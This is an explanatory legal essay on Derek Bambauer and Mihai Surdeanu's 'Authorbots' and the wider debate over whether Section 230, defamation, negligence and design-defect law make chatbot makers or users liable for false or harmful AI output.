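# Derek Bambauer on liability for defamatory and harmful AI output

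## The legal question and Derek Bambauer's work on it

Chatbots sometimes make false statements about real people or give false advice that injures the person who follows it. The law can hold liable the company that built or runs the chatbot, or the user who prompted the text. If it holds neither liable, the injured person bears the loss.

In the United States, two bodies of law determine which of these happens. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, sets out when one party must compensate another; defamation and negligence are torts. Section 230, a 1996 federal statute, blocks many such claims against online services when someone else supplied the harmful words. The statute predates ChatGPT, and lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot's words count as someone else's.

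Derek Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, has taken an unusually protective view of chatbot makers. In the essay *Authorbots* (2023), he and Mihai Surdeanu, a computer scientist at the University of Arizona, argued that Section 230 shields these companies from more defamation claims than most commentators think, that users run a bigger risk than people commonly believe, and that the shield is good policy.

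### The author and the symposium

Derek Bambauer came to law from engineering. He worked from 1996 to 2001 at Lotus Development Corporation, a software company within IBM, where he was a principal systems engineer, according to his University of Florida Levin College of Law biography. After Harvard Law School, he spent two years at Harvard's Berkman Center on a project that tested how countries such as China, Iran and Vietnam censor the internet. His articles since then are mostly about censorship, cybersecurity and intellectual property. His engineering background shows in "Authorbots", where he and Surdeanu wrote that "All software code of any appreciable length has bugs" and cited one of his cybersecurity articles for the point that errors have to be managed because they can't be eliminated.

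The essay appeared in a 2023 symposium on artificial intelligence and speech in the *Journal of Free Speech Law*. In another contribution, *Large Libel Models?* (2023), Eugene Volokh, a law professor at UCLA and fellow of the Hoover Institution, tentatively concluded that an AI company can be at fault for a libel once it has notice of a specific falsehood and refuses to act. Jane Bambauer, a professor of law and journalism at the University of Florida, contributed *Negligent AI Speech* (2023), which examines whether chatbot companies owe anyone a legal duty to be careful about the advice their chatbots give. "Authorbots" acknowledges suggestions from both Volokh and Jane Bambauer, and the two Bambauers had already written several articles together.

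Within a year, the White House Council of Economic Advisers cited the essay in *An Economic Framework for Understanding Artificial Intelligence* (2024), in that year's Economic Report of the President, though for a point that favors plaintiffs. The Council reasoned that because the link between a model's training data and its output is often opaque, an injured person may have no practical way to enforce liability against anyone except the operator. It weighed this against the risk that liability would greatly limit adoption of the technology. Derek Bambauer and Surdeanu had drawn a conclusion closer to the opposite from the same fact, arguing that a plaintiff can hardly prove a chatbot composed a statement afresh when its output matches one already online.

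Derek Bambauer's University of Florida curriculum vitae, which runs to mid-2025, lists works after "Authorbots" on AI and copyright and on liability for software, but none on who should be liable for a chatbot's false output. Most of the court decisions also came after "Authorbots", so any application of its argument to them is an inference.

### How a chatbot comes to produce a falsehood

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from an enormous body of text. Given a prompt, the model estimates which word or piece of a word is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats the process with the longer text until the answer is complete. The law firm Quinn Emanuel writes in *Defamation in the AI Era* that the design is for generating text, not retrieving it. Sentences like "Professor X was convicted of Y" are common in news reports, so the model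 can produce a fluent one about a professor who has never been in court. The prediction step itself does not check the sentence against court records.

A false statement that a model generates without support in its sources is usually called a hallucination. Goldberg, reviewing Volokh's article for the legal website Jotwell, gives the example of a user who asks which crimes a named law professor has been convicted of and gets back a fabricated list. The question presupposes that the professor has convictions, and the wording of a prompt affects the output. Even the same prompt can produce different answers at different times, which makes it hard to show afterwards what a particular user saw.

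An AI system can produce a damaging falsehood by combining facts that might each be accurate about someone. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a suit by a man who alleged that an AI summary in Microsoft's Bing search engine had mixed facts about him with facts about someone with a similar name who had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy.

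"Authorbots" describes the technology as of spring 2023, and its account is now dated. Derek Bambauer and Surdeanu called ChatGPT an auto-completion tool on steroids, with no capacity to reason. Many models now work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer, but they still hallucinate. In *Inevitable Errors*, Lidsky and Daves write specifically about these "reasoning models" and still want defamation law to leave some room for hallucinations, as it does for certain unavoidable human mistakes.

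### Defamation, negligence and defective design

Scholars focus mostly on Section 230, but it matters only if the injured person has a claim to begin with. By April 2026, many of the suits over chatbots depended on ordinary tort law, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). One was *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia libel case that OpenAI won.

Defamation is a false statement of fact about an identifiable person that harms the person's reputation and is communicated to someone else with the required fault. The plaintiff must prove each of these elements. Insults and opinions do not qualify because they are not statements of fact. Libel, the written form of defamation, is the relevant one for most chatbot output.

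In defamation law, publication means communicating a statement to at least one person other than its subject. Volokh, in *What "Publication" Means in Defamation Cases*, points out that courts have always applied libel law to private letters, and concludes that a chatbot's reply to a single user qualifies. If a chatbot produces a lie about me, it is published if my employer asked the question, but not if I asked and nobody else has read the answer. A claim against the user requires a separate publication. My employer would have to pass the lie on or at least, in an example from "Authorbots", have somebody looking over their shoulder while the text appears.

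The required fault depends on who the plaintiff is. Public figures, such as politicians and celebrities, must prove actual malice, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and doesn't require ill will. Private individuals generally need to show only negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care over the truth. Derek Bambauer and Surdeanu note that the Supreme Court has not fully settled the rule for private figures. Both standards depend on what the defendant knew or should have done. This is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a reporter, because normally no employee of the company has seen the sentence before the user does.

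Negligence is also a tort in its own right, covering physical injury and other harms. The plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused damage. Causation must be both factual (the harm would not have happened otherwise) and legal (the link is close enough for the law to count). Duty comes first, and the court decides whether one exists. Jane Bambauer stresses that without a duty the claim fails early, no matter how careless the defendant was or how bad the injury.

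A common example in this literature is a chatbot that wrongly identifies a poisonous mushroom as edible. Middle Tennessee State University's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* discusses a similar case involving a printed book, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, in which two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms that a published guide had described as safe. They sued the publisher for negligently failing to check the book and for selling a defective product. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected both theories because it feared that liability would discourage people from sharing ideas.

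The second theory in that case is a design defect claim, which falls under product liability. A design defect is a flaw in how a product was designed, and plaintiffs often prove one by pointing to a safer alternative that the maker could feasibly have used. A classic example is a car whose fuel tank ruptures in minor collisions. Courts have been reluctant to treat a book as a product when the harm comes from the meaning of its words, but software has features as well as words. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the plaintiffs challenged Snapchat's Speed Filter, which let users display their speed on a photo or video. Users apparently believed that the app would reward them for going fast, and three people allegedly died doing so. The Ninth Circuit let the claim proceed despite Section 230 because the complaint was about the filter's design. Someone suing over a chatbot would therefore want to attribute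 the harm to the software's design, as in *Lemmon*, while the company would want to attribute it to the meaning of the words, as in *Winter*.

### Section 230 and the material contribution test

The central sentence of *47 USCS § 230* bars courts from treating a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider".

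If a Facebook user falsely posts that a neighbor robbed a shop, the neighbor can sue the user but not Facebook. The neighbor generally cannot sue people who share the post either, because Section 230 protects users as well as services. Complaining to Facebook first makes no difference. A bookshop can become liable once it knows that it is selling a defamatory book, but since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) courts have read Section 230 as removing that kind of liability for online services. The statute's exceptions, which include federal criminal law and intellectual property, do not cover ordinary defamation.

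The answer then depends on who the "information content provider" is. The statute defines it as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". Because of the words "in part", two parties can both be responsible for the same statement, and a service that helped to develop it loses its protection even if a user wrote most of it. Read literally, though, this definition would eliminate the statute's protection, since every website contributes something to what its users post, even if only the text box.

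Many courts have therefore adopted a narrower test, known as material contribution, under which a service loses protection only if it helped to create what is *unlawful* about the content. The leading case, *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), concerned a roommate-matching site. The Ninth Circuit held that the company was protected for an open box in which users described the roommate they wanted, even when they stated discriminatory preferences, because those preferences came from the users. It was not protected for its search and email systems, which it had designed to limit listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children.

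In *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009), a service lost protection for material it did not write. Accusearch sold the contents of confidential telephone records, which it had paid outside researchers to obtain for disclosure, and the disclosure was illegal. The Tenth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that a service is responsible for content if it "specifically encourages development of what is offensive" about that content, while a neutral conduit stays protected.

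A defendant that loses Section 230 protection can still win the case. Roommates.com escaped liability because the court later read the federal housing law as not covering shared homes. The statute lets a defendant end a case early, before the expense of arguing about truth, fault and damage.

### The defense of Section 230 before chatbots

That early exit was central to Derek Bambauer's writing on the statute well before ChatGPT. In 2020, both presidential candidates wanted to repeal Section 230. Between July 2020 and January 2021, Bambauer published three commentaries with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, arguing against repealing or narrowing it.

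*How Section 230 reform endangers internet free speech* argues that without immunity, platforms would remove lawful speech along with unlawful speech. If a politician threatens to sue over a user's criticism, the platform can remove the risk by deleting the post, and it loses at most one customer among millions. The problem is worse at scale. Twitter was handling half a billion posts a day, so it had to rely on software that deletes some lawful posts and misses some unlawful ones. In *Trump's Section 230 reform is repudiation in disguise*, Bambauer added that plaintiffs can change a company's behavior without winning, because the cost of evaluating complaints, and perhaps defending against them in court, is enough.

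The third piece, *What does the day after Section 230 reform look like?*, is more measured than the titles of the other two suggest. Bambauer predicted that a repeal would bring a wave of lawsuits and lead small sites to close their comment sections. In the long run, he expected social media content to look much the same, because the First Amendment would protect most of what Section 230 protects now. He expected the lasting damage to fall on start-ups that couldn't afford the screening and the lawyers. This forecast is plausible, but he didn't estimate how many companies a narrower statute would stop.

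The argument about errors at scale applies easily to chatbots, but the argument about silencing users applies less well. A company that blocks a chatbot's sentence about a professor doesn't delete anyone's post, although it may also block true and useful answers.

Bambauer's October 2020 commentary is harder to apply to chatbots. In it, he described an information content provider as, intuitively, "the author or speaker of the material at issue", and thought that platforms rarely qualify. His exceptions were a site that requires its users to include certain content and a site whose own employee writes part of the content. A chatbot's answer matches neither exception. No employee drafts it, and often no outsider has written the same sentence before. If Section 230 is still to protect the company, someone else must count as the source of the words.

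## Whether Section 230 protects chatbot output

Derek Bambauer and Surdeanu look for that other source in the documents a chatbot was trained on and the prompt its user typed. They describe four situations that differ in where the falsehood came from, and the company's claim to immunity is much stronger in some than in others.

An invented example can illustrate all four. Harriet Pell is the treasurer of a primary school. A parent asks ChatGPT about her and reads that she stole $40,000 from the school's building fund. The accusation is false, and it counts as published because the parent read it. Pell wants to sue OpenAI.

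### One libel, four origins

Suppose the accusation against Pell is a plain hallucination. No document in the training data accuses her of anything, but the model has attached to her name a pattern from news stories about treasurers who embezzled. Derek Bambauer and Surdeanu accept that the chatbot is then probably the information content provider, at least in part, and that Section 230 does not apply. They concede this even though they conclude that the statute has "significant capacity to shield ChatGPT".

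They don't expect Pell to win, though. They doubt she could prove fault against software that has no mind, and they think damages would deter nothing, because a chatbot that makes any errors will eventually produce a false statement about somebody. The deterrence argument is weak. Car makers can't eliminate brake failures either, but the prospect of paying damages gives them a reason to make failures rarer.

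Suppose instead that a local blogger accused Pell of stealing from the building fund, and the chatbot rewords the accusation. The authors think Section 230 probably protects the company in this case. Most courts treat restating and summarizing as ordinary publishing work, and the statute protects that work. The cases they cite include *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), in which the Sixth Circuit protected Google from liability for the text snippets it automatically generates under search results. They also cite *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), in which the Ninth Circuit held that a newsletter's operator did not become the author of someone else's email by choosing and lightly editing it.

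These precedents support protection for copied text more strongly than for paraphrase. A snippet quotes the page it came from, while a chatbot's rewording may not show that the claim came from a blogger. The protection also applies only if the meaning stays the same. If the blogger had written that auditors questioned Pell about missing money, and the chatbot said that Pell stole it, the accusation of theft would be new content and Section 230 would not protect the company.

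Protection is stronger if the chatbot's sentence matches the blogger's almost word for word. The model might have arrived at the same words by its usual recombination of fragments, and a formalist court could then call the chatbot their creator. Pell would struggle to prove this, because ChatGPT kept no record of where its answers came from, and the authors thought that logging this would soon become unwieldy and expensive. They expect courts to treat a match as retrieval, whatever happened inside the model. They also see a benefit in this rule, because a company that finds the blog post after Pell complains can use it as a defense and delete it from the training data. The rule does give the company a reason to search, but less reason to delete, since an immune company would owe nothing for leaving the post in the data.

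In the remaining situation, the user's question prompts the libel. "Who is Harriet Pell?" gets a harmless answer, but "How did Harriet Pell hide the money she stole?" gets a story about forged invoices. The authors knew of no case with similar facts and leave the outcome open. The company would lose protection if it had materially contributed to what makes the answer unlawful, and they point out that nobody designed ChatGPT to defame people. A court might also call the chatbot a "neutral tool", meaning a feature with both lawful and unlawful uses. In *Universal Communication Systems v. Lycos* (2007), the First Circuit took this approach to the standard features of a message board. Whether it suits a chatbot depends partly on whether ChatGPT produces libel mainly when users steer it or also in reply to neutral questions, and partly on whether judges see a chatbot as one more web tool or as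 something new.

The user who asked about the hidden money is more exposed to liability, because Section 230 does not protect people for information they help to create. That user could be liable for passing the story on with the required fault. The authors suggest that plaintiffs may have to sue users alongside companies, and that courts would then have to work out how much each contributed.

That division is harder than it looks. In the example, the user alleged the theft and the chatbot added the forged invoices. If no document or prompt mentions the invoices, the chatbot is the provider of that part under the authors' own reasoning about invented statements. The user's share of the blame does not clear the company, because the statute's definition covers anyone responsible "in part". The neutral tool argument therefore works best when the chatbot merely repeats the user's accusation.

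Derek Bambauer and Surdeanu also acknowledge that OpenAI might fall outside Section 230 because people working for it choose new training material and rank the model's answers. They raise this problem in their account of the technology but do not include it in their four situations. It is a central argument against immunity in 2026 testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee: the company selects the data, fine-tunes the model and sets the parameters, so it is responsible for the output. The material contribution test partly answers this argument, because training that makes every answer more fluent adds nothing in particular to the lie about Pell.

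### The policy case for immunity

Derek Bambauer and Surdeanu also think that Section 230 *ought* to cover ChatGPT, "particularly in its early development". Congress wanted interactive technology to grow without the threat of ruinous liability. As in the Brookings commentaries, the concern is that screening would be costly and still miss some falsehoods. Bambauer and Surdeanu weighed this cost against a harm they considered small, writing that few people took ChatGPT's answers seriously in 2023 and that those who understood machine learning took them even less seriously.

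This recommendation is broader than their legal analysis. They do not say whether Congress should extend the statute to accusations that a chatbot invents, which are the cases where a company most needs its protection.

Matt Perault, who now heads AI policy at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, described the drawbacks of liability more fully in *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT* (2023). If any user's prompt could lead to a lawsuit, a company would cut features or admit only users it had vetted, and it might need a different product for each state. Like Derek Bambauer in the Brookings commentaries, Perault expects start-ups to suffer most. He does not think the existing statute prevents any of this. Perault proposes a separate, narrow immunity that would last two years while researchers gathered data on what the models generate and what harm it does.

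In its reply, *Sorry Sydney*, the Washington advocacy group Public Knowledge accepts that big companies can bear lawsuits more easily than small ones. But it points out that the same is true of restaurants sued for food poisoning, and nobody concludes that small restaurants should face less liability. The comparison is only partly fair, because a restaurant can inspect its food before serving it, whereas a chatbot company can't read each answer before the user does.

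Jess Miers, a Section 230 specialist who now teaches law at the University of Akron, took the authors' side in *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023), on the website Techdirt. She warned that people could bait a chatbot into unlawful answers and then sue over them, making it a "perpetual litigation machine". Defamation law's publication requirement already blocks such suits when the plaintiff is the only reader.

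Volokh opposes immunity, but in a post on the aggregate costs of liability he accepts that once courts allow any claims over AI output, many more will follow, "sound or not". *The First Stab Theory*, another post on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, sets out what he considers perhaps the strongest argument for immunity, which is that a chatbot's answer can be a useful, tentative starting point for research. This argument is weaker the less users check the answers.

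### The case against immunity

Most arguments against protection start from the statute's text. Perault finds it hard to imagine a court denying that a chatbot "develops" content when it drafts text on request, or even when it summarizes search results. Public Knowledge argues that a model transforms its training material so thoroughly that the output is new information. At most, it argues, the company is a co-creator with the people who wrote the training data and perhaps the user, and co-creators get no protection. Someone who watches defamatory videos and then makes a video repeating their claims can't escape liability by citing their source, and Public Knowledge would apply the same rule to a chatbot.

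The law's drafters, Senator Ron Wyden and former congressman Christopher Cox, agree. They wrote in *The authors of Section 230* (2023) that the statute does not protect anyone who creates content even in part, and that generative AI applications create content "by definition". SiliconANGLE's *Internet under fire* (2026) reports that Wyden still held this view in February 2026, though he recalled that he and Cox had written the law to protect start-ups.

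Derek Bambauer and Surdeanu knew that the drafters disagreed with them, and their answer is reasonable. Statements by two legislators 27 years after a law passed do not bind a court. Courts have also declined to read "in part" literally. A chatbot can compose a sentence without contributing to what makes it unlawful. If the blogger accused Pell of theft and the chatbot rephrases the accusation, the unlawful part came from the blogger.

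Volokh, the most prominent critic, largely accepts this. In *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*, he cites "Authorbots" in a footnote and allows that a program which accurately restates its training data may be immune. He mainly objects to immunity for invented accusations. Someone who assembles a libel by copying each word from a different web page is still its author, he argues, because the defamatory meaning comes from the arrangement. Derek Bambauer and Surdeanu reach the same conclusion for different reasons, so they and Volokh largely agree on the two clearest situations, invented accusations and faithful restatements. Perault and Public Knowledge disagree with them more, since they would deny protection to much of the restatement as well.

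Volokh's best-known objection is that immunity would leave the injured person with nobody to sue. A Facebook post has an author who can be sued, at least in theory, but a libel that a chatbot makes up does not. "Authorbots" does not claim immunity for libels the chatbot makes up, however, and where it does claim immunity, Pell can look for the blogger to sue.

The objection is stronger against the neutral tool argument. Suppose the parent asks the leading question, reads the story about forged invoices and tells no one. The parent has published nothing, so if the company is also immune, Pell has no one to sue, even though the parent now has a detailed, false account of her committing a crime. The authors could answer that the parent already suspected her, so the added harm is small. That is plausible if the parent began with the accusation, but less so if the parent had only heard a vague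 rumor.

The same post makes a less noticed point that is harder for the authors to answer. People who read a defamatory claim on a blog know that it comes from a blogger. When a chatbot repeats the claim, its readers associate it with the chatbot and give it as much credibility as they give the software. A faithful paraphrase of an obscure blog can therefore do more damage than the blog did. The authors would have to reply that people don't trust chatbots much.

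Miers has since moved towards the critics. In Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026), Miers says that chatbot companies at least partly create the output, and so fall outside Section 230, because the systems express their developers' editorial choices. Miers still finds it hard to justify liability where a company took reasonable precautions and a user deliberately got around them. At the event where Wyden spoke, Miers also warned that a blanket exclusion of generative AI would endanger activities that courts have long protected, such as ranking third-party material or editing it without changing its meaning, the latter being close to what Derek Bambauer and Surdeanu call restating.

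### The premises of 2023 in 2026

The claim that few people take chatbots seriously has held up worst. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults, found that 49% use chatbots, 24% use them at least daily, and 42% use them to search for information. Six in ten read the AI summaries above search results. The share using ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44%, though Pew changed the question's wording in between. By August 2026, ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users worldwide, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

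There is also some evidence on whether users believe what chatbots tell them. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 44% of chatbot users trust the news they get from chatbots, against 17% of non-users. Across 27 markets, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, but only 4% of respondents said they always or often click through to the original source. This weakens the "first stab" argument, since more than half of the people who use chatbots for news do not regularly check the source.

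None of these surveys measured whether a reader would believe an accusation against a school treasurer, but it is no longer safe to assume that most readers would dismiss one. This weakens both the policy case, which balanced a high cost of liability against a low risk of harm, and the reply to Volokh's point about credibility. The authors did limit their claim to the time of writing and to the technology's early development. Their reading of the statute is unaffected, because Section 230 applies whether or not anyone believes the statement.

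Their description of the software as a text generator that neither reasons nor looks anything up matters more to that reading. Many chatbots now do both. Search-backed systems such as Bing Chat and Google's AI Overviews find relevant documents and write their answers from them. Derek Bambauer's listed publications do not address how this affects the argument, so what follows is a reconstruction.

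Search helps the company when the summary is faithful, because the blogger's post is available and the answer looks more like a restatement than anything ChatGPT produced from its training data in 2023. If the summary is wrong, search helps Pell, because her lawyer can compare the answer with the page it relied on. Reasoning is riskier for the company. A model might find sources stating that Pell kept the accounts, that $40,000 went missing and that she resigned a month later, and infer that she took the money. Only the accusation lacks a source. An inference of this kind falls outside the authors' defense of restatement, which requires that the chatbot add no new meaning.

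Tracing has also improved. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) presented *OLMoTrace*, a system that compares a model's answer with everything the model was trained on, which for one of their models means 3.2 billion documents. They sort the text in advance so the system can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. It finds the longest passages that appear word for word in the data, keeps the most distinctive ones and displays the documents that contain them. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer. "Authorbots" envisioned a running log of each answer's sources, and OLMoTrace avoids the expense of keeping one by searching after the answer is written.

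The legal effect is smaller than the technical one. A match proves that the words existed before the chatbot produced them, but not that the model took them from that document, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading the matches as causes. Independent creation is therefore about as hard to prove as it was in 2023, and the argument about near-verbatim copies still holds. But a company with such a tool can now find the blogger's exact words easily.

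It is less useful to Pell. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that a company should not be able to defend an answer as a "remix" of its training data if the plaintiff proves that the falsehood never existed in any form before. A search for exact wording can't prove that, because the blogger may have used other words. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), researchers renamed the variables and other identifiers in code, and OLMoTrace then fell far behind a rival method at finding the source of any piece longer than 15 tokens (words or parts of words). The test used code, but paraphrase breaks up exact matches in prose in the same way.

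OLMoTrace also needs the complete training data, which companies often keep private. Pell would probably need a court order for the search, and courts normally grant one only after a case has survived the early stage at which Section 230 is supposed to end it. This creates a procedural problem for the authors' scheme, because a judge may need to know where the accusation came from before deciding whether the company is immune, and finding out is part of the expense that immunity is meant to spare. The authors foresaw that the added complexity would cost companies money. Losing the immunity argument early has also recently become more expensive. Cope (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that a Ninth Circuit panel held in August 2026 that Meta could not immediately appeal the denial of Section 230 protection. An AI company in the same position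 could be right about the statute and still have to litigate the whole case before an appeals court agreed.

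## Who is at fault: negligence, duty and product design

Suppose Section 230 does not protect OpenAI from Harriet Pell's claim, because ChatGPT invented the theft instead of repeating a blogger's accusation. Pell would still have to prove fault. As a private person, she would need to show negligence, which is a lower standard than the actual malice a senator would have to show. Derek Bambauer and Surdeanu doubt that she could, but Volokh thinks she might.

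### A program without a mind

Tort law generally requires a link between the harm and something the defendant chose to do, but Derek Bambauer and Surdeanu see no human choice behind a hallucinated sentence. Even if a court pretended that OpenAI was the speaker, they think the claim would probably fail, because "measuring mental state is impossible when there is no mind".

The argument is strong against a claim of actual malice. Before Pell complains, nobody at OpenAI knows the accusation exists, so nobody can know it is false. The argument is weak against a negligence claim, because negligence is not a mental state. A driver who fails to notice a red light and runs it is negligent because a careful driver would have noticed. The authors nearly concede this in a footnote, which says that negligence law typically concerns whether the defendant took sufficient precautions.

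OpenAI can take precautions even though ChatGPT can't. Ayres and Balkin (2024) treat AI programs as risky agents without intentions and would apply objective standards to the people behind them. In their view, people can be liable for negligently using a badly trained program, designing a risky one, or hosting one that creates foreseeable dangers.

### What damages can deter

The authors also argue that liability would achieve nothing, because some errors are certain to happen. They compare ChatGPT to the proverbial monkey at a typewriter, which will eventually type anything, and write that using defamation law to change this is "to seek to command the tides".

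According to an article in Lawfare, the purpose of product liability is to induce producers to take precautions that are "cost justified in terms of damages averted". The objection would be a good one if the purpose were to eliminate errors. Judge Learned Hand put the idea of cost-justified precautions into a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Omitting a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss.

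Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot makes 1,000 false accusations a year against private individuals, and each does $20,000 of damage. A software check would prevent 600 of them, averting $12 million of harm, at a cost of $3 million a year, including the value of the useful answers it blocks by mistake. A careful company would install it, and a company that didn't could owe $12 million. A second check would prevent 200 of the remaining 400 accusations, but it would cost $10 million and avert only $4 million of harm, so negligence law would not require it. The threat of damages would therefore prevent 600 false accusations a year, though 400 would continue.

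The example assumes that every victim sues and wins. If only one in ten did, the company would expect to pay $1.2 million for omitting the first check. That is less than the check costs, so the company would have no financial reason to install it. This is a realistic problem because chatbot answers appear on private screens and many victims will never hear about them. It is a better reason to doubt that liability will deter companies than the one the authors give, but it does not support immunity, which would reduce the expected payment to zero.

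### Volokh's account of negligent design

In *AI And Free Speech*, a podcast he hosts with Jane Bambauer, Volokh says negligence here means careless design by the company. He gives this as his answer to the odd question of whether a program behaved like a reasonable computer program. He borrows the method from design defect cases, so much depends on which safer designs were available.

His main example is a check on quotations. Before the user sees an answer, the software would look up each quotation in the training data and block any that it can't find there. This is easier than checking facts in general, because the software only has to find matching words. The check also targets an especially harmful kind of error, since readers take quotation marks as a sign that somebody said or wrote the words.

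The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* suggests other options if the check proves infeasible. The program could use quotation marks only in fiction and hypotheticals. Users would lose little, because most of the quotations were wrong in many of Volokh's 2023 tests. The program could also recheck any answer that seems to accuse someone of misconduct. When Volokh asked ChatGPT for law professors convicted of crimes, it named one who had supposedly faced plagiarism allegations, then withdrew the claim when he asked for more detail. Volokh takes this as a sign that automatic rechecking might work. The evidence is thin, because a program that withdraws claims when questioned may also withdraw true ones.

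Volokh also noticed that OpenAI's 100-page report on GPT-4 discussed hate speech, self-harm and attack planning but never mentioned libel, defamation or reputation. The omission could matter in court, because a California decision he cites treated a manufacturer's failure to consider a type of injury as evidence in a design defect case.

None of these checks covers every libel. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) describes two suits alleging that AI summaries of real documents overstated the accusations in them, which a summary can do without any false quotations. Goldberg explains in his Jotwell review that the design theory also helps only private figures who can prove actual injury.

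Derek Bambauer and Surdeanu also object to design claims in a footnote about *Lemmon v. Snap*, the Speed Filter case, which they consider a hard case that made bad law. The Ninth Circuit denied that it was letting plaintiffs plead their way around Section 230, but Bambauer and Surdeanu say it did just that. They argue that generally allowing negligent design claims to bypass the statute would gut its immunities. The concern is reasonable, since almost every harmful post reaches its readers through some feature that a company designed. Plaintiffs have since used the same approach against chatbots. According to AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability*, the plaintiff in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a since-settled suit over a teenager's suicide, alleged faulty design choices to avoid First Amendment scrutiny.

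But the objection has limited force against Volokh's theory. His quotation check targets words that a chatbot made up, and "Authorbots" already accepts that Section 230 probably doesn't cover those. The objection matters more when a chatbot accurately repeats a blogger's accusation and the plaintiff argues that a better design would have left it out.

### Notice and disclaimers

Suppose Pell complains to OpenAI and sends it the school's audited accounts, which show that no money is missing. An employee now has good reason to think the accusation is false. Volokh proposes in *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, that the company add the accusation to a table of blocked claims. A filter would check each new answer against the table before the user sees it, so the company wouldn't have to retrain the model.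 If OpenAI ignores Pell and ChatGPT keeps repeating the story, the company is acting with knowledge that the story is false or with reckless disregard of whether it is. That is actual malice, so the senator could use this theory too.

Volokh relies on *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989), in which nobody at a newspaper listened to available tapes that might have cleared the man it was accusing. The Supreme Court held that purposely avoiding the truth in this way can amount to actual malice. Volokh also relies on the old rule for bookshops, which *Zeran* set aside only for services that Section 230 protects.

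The filter will miss some rewordings and block some harmless sentences. Volokh would require only reasonable steps and make the company prove that blocking is impractical. He would not expect the company to investigate a real dispute, such as when a credible source accuses Pell and she denies it.

Jane Bambauer is more worried about this system than he is. In their podcast conversation, she points out that people could use complaints to remove true accusations from their records, and that an anxious company might make good answers to related questions worse. Both risks are greatest when the company can't easily check the complaint, which is roughly when Volokh's exception for real disputes starts to apply.

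Derek Bambauer and Surdeanu advise developers to keep emphasizing that their software is "explicitly not designed for accuracy, let alone truth". Volokh thinks that a warning does not prevent a libel claim. The user may have accepted the company's terms, but Pell never did, so the user's agreement can't waive her rights. Libel law has also long held people liable for repeating a rumor, even when they say that it is only a rumor, because a doubtful accusation can still do harm. In *Scaling Laws* (2025), a podcast interview with Kevin Frazier, Volokh describes an employer who thinks an accusation has only a 60% chance of being true but will still hire somebody else.

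Volokh accepts that labeling the output as fiction could work, because fiction contains no factual claims about anyone. But companies sell chatbots as broadly reliable, and labeling their output as fiction would ruin the business. Warnings may count for more in court than he expects, since the judge in *Walters* pointed to OpenAI's repeated warnings in ruling for the company, according to AEI.

Volokh sets out doubts about his own design theory on The Volokh Conspiracy. Lay jurors would have to choose between competing experts on what software can do, and they might treat any false statement as proof of bad design. Companies could make their chatbots say less about real people. Like Perault, he also worries about the effect on new competitors. One compromise would allow negligent design claims for injury to people and property but not to reputation.

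The First Amendment strengthens the case for that compromise. A newspaper can take extra care with a story about a private person and more risks with one about a politician, who must prove actual malice. Software may not reliably distinguish the two, so a company that fears negligence claims might restrict what its chatbot says about politicians as well. Volokh calls the question "a hard call". His doubts are mostly about design claims and apply much less to liability after notice, where the company already knows which statement is false and who is complaining.

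### Jane Bambauer on the duty of care

Jane Bambauer's "Negligent AI Speech" is about physical injury. Suppose a chatbot tells a forager that a mushroom is safe, and she eats it and is poisoned. Jane Bambauer focuses on whether the chatbot's company owed the forager a duty of care.

She suggests that courts should start by presuming that, for tort duties, AI output is "the same as Google search results or mass media products," as quoted in *Negligent AI Speech*, a summary of the essay from the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications. Books, conversations and social media posts contain plenty of bad advice, and the law rarely lets people sue over it for negligence. One reason, according to the summary, is that strangers have little cause to trust each other's advice about health.

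The closest precedent is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the mushroom guide case, in which the Ninth Circuit held that the publisher had no duty to investigate the book's accuracy. If a chatbot's answer is like a page of that guide, the forager's claim fails for lack of a duty. But the court contrasted the guide with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be like the charts, a remark the forager's lawyer would quote.

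*Winter* also left open claims for fraudulent, intentional or malicious misrepresentation. In *Other Torts (Besides Libel) and Liability for AI Companies* (The Volokh Conspiracy), Volokh notes that there is little other case law and suggests applying his notice theory here too. A company that learns that its chatbot is inventing a quotation from a medical source and does nothing about it would be in a much worse position than Putnam.

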